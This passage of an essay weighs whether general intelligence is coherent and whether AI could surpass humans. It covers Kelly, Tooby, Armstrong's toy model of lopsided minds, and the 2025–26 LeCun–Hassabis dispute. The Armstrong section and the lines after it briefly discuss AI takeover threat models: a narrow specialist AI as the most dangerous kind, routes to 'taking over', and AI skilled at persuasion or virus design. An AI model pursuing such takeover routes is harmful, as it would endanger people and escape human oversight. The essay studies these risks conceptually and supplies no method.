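Fodor's demand for one consistent sense is fair, and the first sense suits the phrase "smarter than humans" best. In that sense, it is almost true by definition that an AI smarter than humans would have the superpowers, since hacking and persuasion are things people do. The claim that it would rapidly improve itself still needs evidence that the abilities improve one another, because that doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligence".

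### Whether every gain has a cost

Kelly's second heresy relies on the engineering rule that a designer can't optimise everything at once. He argues that a mind built to do everything would be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably but none of them very well. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, made a stronger claim in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), that any program that helps a mind with one kind of problem "makes you stupid about others".

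Tooby thinks that comparing parents with children misleads us into treating intelligence as a substance that one person has more of, because the parent seems to know everything the child knows and more. To fit into a small brain, a program has to discard nearly all the information it receives and keep what matters for its task. A program for reading facial expressions keeps the wrong information for judging distances. Two good programs can also conflict. When Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, his terror of falling interfered with his need to get to safety.

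Most of the reply comes from Tooby himself, who says that brains get round the law by bundling many specialised programs, which he calls "idiot savants", and working out when to use each one. As the bundle grows, it handles more problems well, though there are always some it handles badly. The law therefore limits each program much more than it limits a mind, and it doesn't prevent a machine from having a bigger and better bundle than ours.

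The engineer's rule has a similar gap, because it applies only to designs with the same resources. Suppose skill at a task depends only on how much brainpower a mind gives it, and five human specialists each give ten units to a different task. A machine that splits ten units evenly among the five tasks has two for each and loses to every specialist, but one with 100 units has 20 for each and beats them all. Kelly is right that a specialist can beat a generalist of the same size, since a machine that gave all 100 units to one task would beat the generalist at that task. But a machine doesn't have to beat other machines to be smarter than humans.

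The evidence also counts against a strict trade-off between abilities. If every gain in one ability meant a loss in another, scores on different tests should correlate negatively, at least among minds of similar size. They correlate positively among both people and language models. The language models vary greatly in size, which could hide a trade-off. But although the Claude models are relatively stronger at software than at mathematics, that difference is small compared with the progress from one generation to the next.

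### A specialist that wins

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, took the possibility of a severe trade-off seriously. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, he suggested that general intelligence might be much harder to build than most people who worried about AI supposed, since decades of progress had produced chess programs and quiz champions but no general minds. Another forum user, Wei Dai, replied that evolution had filled niches such as chemical engineering and programming with one general species that learns to specialise, rather than a separate species for each. This would be odd if specialists were always the better design.

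Armstrong answered with the toy model of social, spatial and scientific intelligence. To allow for Dai's point, he multiplied the three scores to get a mind's power, so a very low score on any of them was a severe handicap. He then supposed that three particular minds would take equal effort to build.

| Mind (social, spatial, scientific) | Power (product) | Sum | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|
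| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 | 45 | 5 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 | 110 | 5 |

The lopsided mind is the most powerful, so someone who wanted power would build that one. If people score 13 on every ability, their power is 2,197. The lopsided mind is worse than people at two of the three abilities, so it isn't smarter than them in Felten's sense, but it is still more powerful. Armstrong concludes that the most dangerous AI might have the bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one field.

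In the model, builders can't get round this by combining specialists. Armstrong supposes that merging (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) yields only (21, 21, 5), because the parts communicate badly. The merged system has a power of 2,205, less than either part alone. If it kept the best of both, (100, 100, 5), its power would be 50,000. The result therefore depends heavily on how well different abilities can work together. Armstrong chose these numbers for illustration.

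The conclusion also depends on the kind of contest. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them still puts the specialist first. If the weakest score decides, as it might when an opponent can choose where to attack, the all-rounder wins. One commenter noted that a narrow system has only one way of taking over, which has to work, whereas a general one can look for others. But another noted that the person using a tool can supply the general ability it lacks. In the model, (100, 0, 0) has no power alone, but a person with scores of 13 who used it well might act like (100, 13, 13), with a power of 16,900.

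We may not need to settle whether AI is smarter than humans before judging how dangerous it is. Even if Kelly is right that no AI will ever do everything better than us, we would still have good reason to worry about one that is superb at persuasion or at designing viruses.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Kelly's second heresy came up again in December 2025, in a public dispute between two leading AI researchers. On the podcast The Information Bottleneck, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, said there is no such thing as general intelligence. People use the term for human-level intelligence, he argued, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his main example: "Chess. We suck." Our brains lack the speed and memory to search enough possible moves.

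Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a brain is approximately a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, so in principle it could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, as well as science and the 747.

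LeCun and three colleagues responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Kelly made the same objection in 2017, writing that all thinking is equivalent only "if you ignore time". The objection also counts against Deutsch's idea of universal explainers, as the example of the host who tries every seating plan showed.

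LeCun's side has the better argument on that point, but most problems in that space have no pattern to find, so failing at them hardly matters. The chess example also supports Hassabis more than Goldfeder and colleagues allow. They say that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. But people wrote those programs, and a mind that can build specialized programs when it needs them can get around some of its own limits.

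The same applies to the paper's slogan that we shouldn't have one AI folding both our proteins and our laundry. A single system that did both would probably be worse at proteins than a specialist of the same size. But it could still be very good at both if it ran a protein-folding program when needed, much as Tooby's bundles select the right savant for a task.

LeCun and his co-authors want to replace general intelligence with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. They define it as the capacity to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. LeCun calls general intelligence an illusion, but the goal he proposes still depends on comparing machines with people across every human task, which Kelly called meaningless. The paper also leaves open how to decide which tasks outside the human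 range are useful, so one still has to choose how to weight the tasks.

The two researchers disagreed more about vocabulary than about facts. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos in January 2026 that the language models of the time were far from human-level intelligence.

### Kelly's prediction in late 2026

Kelly made two predictions that are easy to confuse. He predicted that no AI would be general purpose, and that no single AI would be better than us at everything we do.

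The first looks wrong in any ordinary sense of "general purpose". GPT-6.2 Astra can work on legal problems and chip design, win unfamiliar games and control a simulated robot. In 2017, each of those tasks would have needed a separate system, if anyone could have built one at all. GPT-6.2 Astra also does some things better than passably, since its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, set a record in mathematics. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said in a 2026 interview that he would probably have called the current models general intelligence if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thought they still couldn't learn from experience.

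In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), Kelly wrote that we call our own intelligence general purpose because it can solve more kinds of problems than the other minds we have met. By that test, the language models of 2026 are far more general than any AI he could have known in 2017. Kelly could defend his prediction by requiring a general-purpose mind to be the best possible at every task. No AI meets that standard, and the no free lunch theorems suggest that none ever will. But people don't meet it either, and we could then learn nothing from the prediction about what AI will be able to do.

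Kelly's second prediction still holds. The best models still misread some easy pictures, struggle with delicate handling and fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so no AI yet matches or beats even a typical adult at every ordinary task. The number of tasks where AI falls short has been falling quickly, though, and Kelly's argument from trade-offs gives no reason to think it will stop before reaching zero.

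Kelly still thinks there are many types of intelligence. In his September 2025 essay *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, he compares intelligence to water, which people took for an element until chemists split it. He expects researchers to find that intelligence is also a compound, made of dozens or hundreds of cognitive elements such as long-term memory and spatial awareness, and he expects engineers to combine these into thousands of kinds of mind. The essay includes a provisional table of 49 elements, drawn up with ChatGPT's help and coloured by how well AI can already reproduce each one. He may be right that intelligence is a compound, but a machine could still, in principle, outdo humans on every element in the table.
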